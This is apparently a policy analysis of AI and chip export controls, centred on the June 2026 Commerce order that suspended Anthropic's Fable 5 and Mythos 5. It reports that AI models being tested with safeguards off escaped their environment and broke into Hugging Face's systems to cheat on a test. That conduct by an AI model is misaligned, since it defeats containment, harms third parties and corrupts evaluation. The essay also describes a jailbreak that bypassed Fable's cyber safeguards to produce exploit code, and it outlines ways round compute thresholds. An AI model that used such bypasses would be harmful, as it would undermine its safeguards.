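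China requires every public-facing generative AI service to pass a security assessment and register before launch, which contradicts the other assumption, that America can't risk regulating AI because China won't regulate it. More than 700 large models had passed and registered by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving industry, but much weaker evidence that the reviews catch dangerous capabilities, because officials also use them to police political content and the number of registrations doesn't show what was tested.

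Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which outperform the Chinese alternatives. They take this as a sign that China does not put reaching advanced AI quickly above every other goal. But a government that expected a long race might do the same to build up its own chip industry.

Domestic regulation could replace some export controls. If a model failed a safety test before release, nobody would get it, including foreign armies. But a model might pass because it does more good than harm overall, even though foreign saboteurs could also use it. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't explain whether or how their domestic rules would keep such a model from saboteurs.

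### What open-weight developers say

Foreign developers have used American export limits to advertise their own models. The day after Commerce's order against Anthropic in June 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and promoted it as a model without borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, offered its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these announcements responses to the order. Only the timing and the advertising can have been responses, because training a frontier model takes longer than a few days.

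Z.ai's reasons for openness are partly commercial. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Z.ai's product director, Zixuan Li, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". The words "right now" allow for a change of policy once Z.ai has enough foreign customers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) says Chinese developers generally follow a similar strategy of giving away the weights and selling the products around them.

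Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, despite pressure from Washington. A few days earlier, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the answers of another company's model. The Treasury Secretary had said sanctions and an Entity List designation were possible responses. A designation would not by itself stop Americans from downloading Kimi.

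Kratsios had been much friendlier to American open models in August 2025, when he suggested that the government opposed export controls on open weights, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to spread American models and punish Chinese companies for copying them.

Among American developers, Meta promoted its Llama models under the slogan "Open-Source AI: available to all, not just the few". Nvidia, which publishes models as well as selling chips, campaigned for open models in 2026 alongside a trade group called the Little Tech Association. They were reacting to hints that the administration might restrict Chinese open models. Nvidia benefits from Chinese models too, since people who download them may well run them on its chips.

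Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in better ones. Truth on the Market answers that he misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. According to Uren, an anonymous source told Axios that every few months, leading laboratories or their allies ask the administration to ban open-weight models. Ball's worry about investment would apply just as much to a harmless open model, so it is not a security argument.

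### A model far ahead of the rest

Most of these arguments assume that foreign users can get something similar elsewhere. But a developer may build a model far better at finding software flaws than any published model. If a hostile government obtained it six months before anyone else caught up, it could break into banks and power grids before defenders had time to fix the flaws. Even a temporary export limit might then be very useful. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that a model with strong offensive skills could give an attacker real advantages if its safeguards failed.

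Michael Aaron Cody replies in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remain available elsewhere. That may be right about the June order, but it doesn't answer the objection, which concerns a model with no comparable alternative.

A better reply is that the developer of such a model can protect most of its lead by not publishing the weights. It can give defenders access first and delay a wider release until they have fixed the worst flaws. If the government doesn't trust the developer to wait, it can require a delay for everyone, so nobody has to check users' nationality. Those who want to judge models at release already propose such a delay.

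However, a delay for everyone also holds back defenders who are not on the first list, and an incident in July 2026 showed how much that can matter. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with their safeguards turned off when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but they refused to process the real attack commands in its records. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days.

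Uren opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models partly for this reason, but he expects open-weight models to be capable of the same kind of attack before long. The US government could keep an American model with that capability private for a while, but the delay would lose most of its value once a developer in Beijing or Paris published an equivalent.

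## Whether a fixed boundary can keep up with the technology

US export controls on advanced chips are the longest trial of a fixed boundary in AI. BIS set its first numerical limits in October 2022 and replaced one of the measures a year later. It restricted a further chip by letter in 2025, and in 2026 it began reviewing licence applications to export some powerful chips to China case by case.

### Chip limits since 2022

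The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China only if its connections to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second and its processing performance was at least 4,800. Processing performance is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both conditions. It performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its connections carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

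BIS included interconnect speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But Nvidia had to reduce only one of the two figures to comply. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, with an interconnect speed of 400 and almost no other changes, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of the faster H100. Tom's Hardware reports that by late 2023 Chinese organisations were training AI on the H800 without significant problems. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for its V3 model, published in December 2024, and wrote software that let the chips keep calculating while they exchanged data.

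The Bureau of Industry and Security announced new chip limits on 17 October 2023, and they took effect a month later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and added performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. Officials worried that buyers would otherwise combine many smaller chips to match a restricted one.

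| Control | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

For chips under the lighter control, an exporter could notify BIS and learn within 25 days whether it could ship to China without a licence. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres were exempt if they scored below 4,800.

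The density limit makes it much harder to evade the rule by shrinking the chip. Half an A100 would score about 2,500, but it would still need a licence because its density would be the same as the whole chip's, about 6. A quarter of an A100 would score under 1,600 and would not need a licence, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

Nvidia adapted again. In November 2023 SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described three new products, the H20, L20 and L2, as "perfectly straddling the line". The chips' specifications show how little room Nvidia left:

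| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Limit it stays under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | performance of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | performance of 1,600 |

The new rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Fast memory matters most when a model is generating an answer, because the chip must reread the model's weights for each new token. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them. BIS did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

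The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, made chips bound for China or Macau eligible for case-by-case review if they had a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau named Nvidia's H200, which has a processing performance of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, which has a processing performance of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000. Officials seem to have chosen these limits to fit chips already on sale, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to fit the limits.

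These chips are still far above the level at which an exporter needs a licence. The Institute for Progress puts the H200 at almost ten times the threshold, which is correct because the limit for a chip this dense is 1,600. Officials therefore use the 21,000 figure to decide which applications to consider on their merits, not which chips to permit.

Some conditions have little to do with the chip's capabilities. The exporter may ship at most half as many units to China and Macau as it has shipped for use in the United States, and it must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year.

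Even well-chosen chip limits cover only some of the dangerous uses. CNAS, a Washington think tank, pointed out in its *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) that a frontier model takes thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips to train, while a leading specialised model for writing code or predicting proteins takes tens to hundreds. A developer could also train such a specialised model fairly cheaply on gaming chips, most of which BIS exempts. CNAS thought the difference between gaming chips and data-centre chips could not be fully defined.

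### Four ways round a compute threshold

A threshold for models can fail even if every developer reports its training compute honestly. In practice, governments also have to trust the reported figures. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking them.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of specialised material, is the way to make a model more dangerous without crossing the threshold that takes the least compute. Training Llama 3.1 405B on another billion tokens of code that exploits software flaws would take 6 × 405 billion × 1 billion, or about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual formula. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the model's original training compute, yet the model might become much better at hacking, depending on the quality of the data and how good it already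 was at programming.

A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model in January 2025. It trained smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, and they became much better at mathematics. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take fewer than 10²¹ operations. The small model usually remains weaker than the larger one, especially on tasks the examples don't cover. A regulator could add the larger model's training compute to the small model's, but the small model's developer may not know how much compute the larger model used if it belongs to another company.

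A third method is to enlarge a model after training it. In 2023 the South Korean company Upstage took two copies of a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, removed eight layers from each, and stacked the rest. It then trained the resulting 48-layer model, which had 10.7 billion parameters, a little further. The new model kept most of what the old one had learned. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, enlarge it, and train it with another 4 × 10²⁵. Neither training run would reach 10²⁶ operations, but together they would exceed it. Regulators can prevent this by counting all the compute that went into a model's weights, including the compute used to train any earlier models it was built from.

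Counting compute more accurately does not help when the extra compute is used after the export. Many models do better if they can reason for longer or try a problem many times. If a model finds a usable software flaw in one attempt out of 100, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. For a model with 50 billion parameters that writes 100,000 tokens per attempt, this would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one H100 could do in a few hours. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks necessary knowledge will lack it every time. But an attacker can test the results automatically and needs only one that works.

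The exporter can't know how much computing power a customer will use to run the model. Chip controls can limit this if the customer needs many chips, but a few hours on a single H100 are easy to get.

### What falling costs do to a threshold

Developers also keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same level of performance. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. This was a 750-fold drop, compared with the 47-fold drop that the average rate would produce in 18 months.

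If costs fall 13-fold a year, they fall 169-fold in two years. Applying this to a compute threshold requires assuming that the rate continues, that dangerous skills become cheaper as fast as benchmark scores do, and that the compute needed for training falls as fast as the price of running a model. The last assumption is the weakest, because part of the fall in price comes from better chips, which do the same number of operations for less money. Developers also train small models for longer to make them cheap to run, which can leave training compute unchanged.

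The second and third rows below therefore use slower rates. The second assumes that cheaper chips account for a 1.4-fold fall each year. The third uses an older Epoch estimate, based on language models up to 2023, that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months.

| Assumed fall in training compute | Over two years | Compute for what first took 10²⁶ operations |
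|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 169-fold | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 9.3-fold a year | 86-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Half every eight months | 8-fold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |

Even in the slowest case, a developer could use an eighth of the compute to match a model that had been at the threshold two years earlier, so it would not need a licence.

BIS could lower the threshold each year to compensate, but it would soon be regulating ordinary models. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, the figure in the first row. Such a model can run on a good laptop, and many companies could afford to train one.

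Ansari cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months, which makes it 16 times larger after two years. A threshold that once applied to the two or three biggest models would then apply to dozens. European researchers have recommended raising the EU's threshold for extra safety duties from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ for roughly this reason. A government that wants to control only the leading models has to raise its threshold over time, even though keeping a particular dangerous skill from spreading would require lowering it. The EU's AI Act allows officials to update the threshold but gives no formula for doing so.

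### The November 2026 rule

Whatever limits BIS set on chips, a Chinese company could still rent restricted chips in another country. BIS had left such rentals outside the regulations in its 2009 and 2014 opinions, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By 2024, brokers were selling Chinese engineers anonymous access to chips abroad, according to a press report that Brookings cites.

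The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the November rule and wrote it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The limit of 12 million units of processing performance, about 760 H100 chips, is low compared with what frontier developers use. At the 40 per cent efficiency typical of a big training run, that many chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in three months and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese customer just below the limit therefore can't train a frontier model, but it has plenty of computing power for fine-tuning, for training on a larger model's answers, or for the specialised models that worried CNAS.

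Morrison Foerster explains that operators have to add up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads between them, so they cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer's work over several buildings. Operators also need a licence if they start serving such a customer years after the chips arrived. A data centre that was already supplying more than the limit when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

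The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products a shopping site displays or the videos an app plays next. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat to national security. They are also a large business for Chinese internet companies, which would need licences for much of their ordinary foreign computing without the exemption. But a customer can train a language model on the same chips, so the data centre's operator has to know what the customer is running to apply the exemption.

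Software can help only a little with that. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. They were also built to distinguish AI training from other computing, and training a recommender system is also AI training.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and lower standing in the export control system.

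Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres all have to investigate their customers, including anyone in China or another embargoed country who owns or controls them indirectly. Take a Japanese company with 5,000 H100s in Osaka and one Chinese customer, a video app that rents through a subsidiary in Ireland:

1. The app rents 600 chips. This is below the limit, so the operator needs no licence.
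2. It asks for 1,000. The operator traces the Irish subsidiary to its parent in Beijing and would need a licence, but the chips will only recommend videos, so the exemption applies.
3. A year later the app's engineers use the same 1,000 chips to train a language model. The exemption no longer applies, and the operator needs a licence that BIS may or may not grant.

The operator could easily miss the last step, since the customer, the contract and the number of chips have not changed. Under export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so the operator can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. It is less clear how hard the operator has to look when there are no obvious signs.

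The 12 million unit threshold and the list of countries are fixed boundaries that a company can check for itself. The rule otherwise depends on who the customer is and what it is doing. This test is the main part of the rule, and the threshold exempts small customers from it. BIS could hardly have relied on a fixed boundary alone, because the chips it wanted to control were already abroad and had legitimate customers.

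When BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it also removed the rule's worldwide licence requirement for chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few parts, including the worldwide reach of its control over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. American regulations no longer set a compute threshold for exporting a model.

### Revising the limits

Supporters of fixed boundaries expect officials to revise the thresholds. When the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the interconnect test in 2023, it explained in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that the density limit was "designed to preempt future workarounds", and an official promised to keep refining the controls as technology changed.

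The best evidence that revision can work comes from the chips. To comply with the 2022 limits, Nvidia reduced the A100's interconnect speed by a third but kept its processing power. After the 2023 revision, it had to cut processing power too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, then the best chip Nvidia could sell to China. To match one H200 in raw processing, a Chinese developer would have needed more than six H20s, plus the electricity and networking to run them.

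Even the weaker 2022 limits may have slowed some companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to overstate the effect of American policy. But DeepSeek released two of the world's best open-weight models within the following seven months, so the shortage had not kept it far from the frontier.

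But the revisions were slow. The original chip limits took effect on 21 October 2022, and BIS took almost 13 months to close the gap that had allowed A800 sales. The H20 then stayed outside the licence requirement for about 17 months after its design became public. If BIS took 13 months to revise a threshold for models, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score would fall about 16-fold in that time, at Epoch's rate.

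Officials can act faster if they give less warning. When companies complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too suddenly, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. This is a good argument, but short notice makes it harder for companies to plan, and being able to plan is one of the main attractions of a fixed boundary. Frequent revision also makes the rules harder to follow. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed and simplified the calculation, but it also added a second tier, a density measure, a notification procedure and an exemption for gaming chips.

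Revising the limit is more useful for chips than for models. A company that stockpiled A800s in 2023 will want faster chips a few years later, and the revised limit will apply to that purchase. If a developer has already exported a model's weights, lowering the threshold doesn't affect the copies abroad. Their owners can still fine-tune them, enlarge them and run them for longer.

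## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department in effect made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. It could do so because the models ran on Anthropic's own servers, whereas nobody can recall weights that have already gone abroad. Officials judged the two models individually and very quickly, which makes the order the fullest test so far of case-by-case control over an AI model.

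### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software.

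Researchers at Amazon tested Fable that week and found a way to prompt it that bypassed its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. This account comes from Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), which is based on interviews with people on several sides. It reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Amazon develops its own models, but it has also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from a shutdown.

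Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to the passages quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" to export, re-export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement applied until further notice and covered deemed exports, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

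Reporters who saw the letter disagreed about whether Lutnick had given a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg, in a story carried by News Times, reported that he gave none. Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he had cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both accounts can be right if he named a legal category of risk without giving facts to support it.

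The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. By 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for all users.

### Eighteen days of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can provide yet. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that relations improved once Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken a smaller role and its co-founder Tom Brown was meeting Lutnick.

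On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked what facts supported the order, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June.

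That day Lutnick cleared Mythos, but not Fable, for a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, all in the United States. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model too. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which is understandable because officials knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

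Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. His letter recorded three things that Anthropic had agreed to do, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them, without waiting to be asked;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
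- tell the government about malicious activity.

Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change".

Anthropic published a longer list of commitments on the same day. It promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own engineers to help;
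- investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, and share the new safeguards for independent testing;
- set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests;
- work with the rest of the industry towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic had also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's finding might score low on the first measure and high on the last, since Anthropic describes the prompts as close to routine defensive work.

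Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos was still limited to the approved American organisations when the controls ended. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The government therefore kept some influence over who received Mythos even after the law no longer required a licence.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

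David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account in a post described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He wrote that the government had warned Amodei about the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the finding as narrow and said the flaws it exposed were minor and previously known. The company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and predicted that the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing new models.

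Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness", and a person familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the first warnings. A person close to Anthropic responded that officials asked the company in their first call to take Fable down within 90 minutes but gave no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat that day. A White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours", a remark repeated in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

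These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Herrera and Nolan report that officials wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A developer can hardly train and test a new safety classifier in 90 minutes, so in practice this was a demand to withdraw. Amodei may have refused to withdraw the models but been willing to work on a fix. According to We Got This Covered's retelling of Politico's reporting, Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision" by not pulling the model voluntarily, which fits this reading. It doesn't show whether Anthropic took the warning seriously enough.

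Other anonymous reports suggest that officials were worried about more than Amazon's finding. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

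Herrera and Nolan summarise a Washington Post report on an earlier dispute over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had promptly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

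This would help to explain why the order covered Mythos at all. Officials could learn little about Mythos from a way round Fable's safeguards, because Mythos deliberately has fewer safeguards and goes only to selected partners. A fear that those partners might pass it on, or that an outsider had already gained access to it, is a much better reason to restrict it.

Others suspect retaliation. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Two days after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted online that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever", Fortune (2026) reported. But Hegseth's department did not issue the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but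 on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. The public evidence shows that some senior officials disliked Anthropic and that others had a security concern, but not how much each influenced the order.

### The eight-model comparison

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. All eight that it named could produce the single exploit demonstration:

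- five of its own models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8;
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5;
- Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

Anthropic made a slightly weaker claim about the other part of the report, which concerned finding the flaws. It said that "many" less capable models could find the same ones, and named Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

If Anthropic's test results are right, switching off Fable did not keep that exploit from anyone, least of all China. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake in the result. Its post doesn't give the number of attempts each model needed or the amount of help the testers provided.

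The test was also easy. A company source told Thomas and colleagues that the flaws in question were already known and patched. Such flaws may have appeared in the models' training data, and demonstrating a known flaw is usually easier than finding a new one. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how Fable ranks against its rivals at hacking, and Amazon's demonstration is weak evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous.

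Officials most needed to know whether the same technique would unlock worse behaviour on other targets. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any such ability. Testing weaker models on the examples in Amazon's report could not show which account was right.

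Some independent evidence suggests that Anthropic's lead was small. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated multi-step cyberattack. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and the earlier Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and Mythos 5 is newer than the version tested.

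### The order as a procedure

Anthropic received much less process than a company whose ordinary licence application BIS intends to refuse.

| | Refusing a licence | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Other departments | Defense, Energy and State may review the application | No review required |
| Reasons | Specific and in writing, as far as security allows | A category of risk, without supporting facts |
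| Time to respond | 20 days | 90 minutes, according to people close to Anthropic |
| Remedy | An appeal to the head of BIS | A licence application, or talks with the Commerce Secretary |

A refused applicant cannot ship in the meantime either, but Anthropic already had customers who were using the models.

Commerce has some reason to keep its evidence from the public, because publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous. That doesn't explain why it gave Anthropic, which had to fix the problem, only what the company describes as verbal evidence. Kessler told the House committee that CAISI, the department's testing body, is responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This doesn't rule out a jailbreak, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but outsiders would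 need CAISI's own findings to judge. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that the administration told its testing unit to stop publishing while the order was carried out.

The order was also far broader than its stated reason required. Lutnick was worried about military intelligence in a few hostile countries, yet a hospital in Toronto lost access. He could have left out deemed exports. The Biden administration generally did so in its controls on emerging technology because of the effect on business inside the United States, former White House official Chris McGuire said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026). Anthropic could then have kept Fable running for people in the United States by using location checks, though a determined foreigner could evade them with a virtual private network. Instead, the order barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the model that the government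 wanted the company to repair. The agency that Martijn Rasser proposes would have required a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak.

It is harder to say whether the order contradicted the government's earlier testing. American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, but nobody in government has confirmed this. Even if officials approved it, case-by-case review is supposed to let them change their minds when they learn something new. But Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find some jailbreaks, so officials needed to show that this one was worse than expected, not just that it existed.

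Anthropic also had no settled procedure to follow. President Trump had signed his executive order on voluntary reviews only a week before the launch, and agencies had until August to set up the process. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear that Fable would be the first test case.

Commerce corrected itself fairly quickly, clearing Mythos for the first users after 14 days and withdrawing the order after 18, compared with the 62 days BIS took on average to process a licence in 2025. But Fable had been available for only three days before the shutdown, and a smaller company with fewer contacts in Washington might not have got daily meetings. Neither Anthropic nor its customers could tell how long the shutdown would last, because Commerce never published the standard Anthropic had to meet.

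### What the shutdown achieved

Supporters of the order can argue that it made Anthropic's product more secure. Within those 18 days Anthropic trained a classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and began work with its competitors on a common way to judge jailbreaks. Congress might have needed years to achieve as much through legislation. The Commerce Department's spokesman, Benno Kass, presented the two weeks of work before the partial clearance as a success for both security and American leadership in AI.

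Whether the order deserves credit depends largely on what was said in the Friday calls. If Amodei refused to fix the flaw, as Sacks says, Commerce got a repair it could not have got by asking. If Anthropic was willing all along, officials could probably have got the same classifier while Fable kept running, or with only its cybersecurity functions switched off. Fable already sent risky requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic might have widened that filter for a few weeks. Some of the commitments were not new, since Anthropic says they partly reflect nearly two years of earlier work with the government. The list it published contains no dates or measurable targets.

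Critics also object that the order held up security work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Krikorian's company had used the preview version of Mythos to find 271 bugs, which it fixed in a single Firefox release. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched only 97 of them. That backlog left defenders plenty to repair while Mythos was unavailable, so losing it for two weeks probably hurt them less than the open letter implied.

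R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that Commerce restricted Anthropic but not OpenAI, although GPT-5.5 could reportedly reproduce the finding. It argues that such selective use discredits export controls in general and that any future administration could use them against a company it finds inconvenient. Officials could reply that they acted on the model somebody had reported to them, but that would be more convincing if they had then tested the others and published the results, as the four House members asked.

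McGuire takes a position between the two. He thinks the risks are real and credits the administration with recognising them, but calls its methods reactive and chaotic. He also expects other developers to wonder whether they will get a similar letter once somebody finds a flaw in their next model.

### Releases since June

Officials have since intervened at an earlier stage, for example by asking OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed but said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

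Kessler told Congress in July that the June restrictions were a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). At the same hearing, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The June restrictions therefore give developers a strong reason to follow it.

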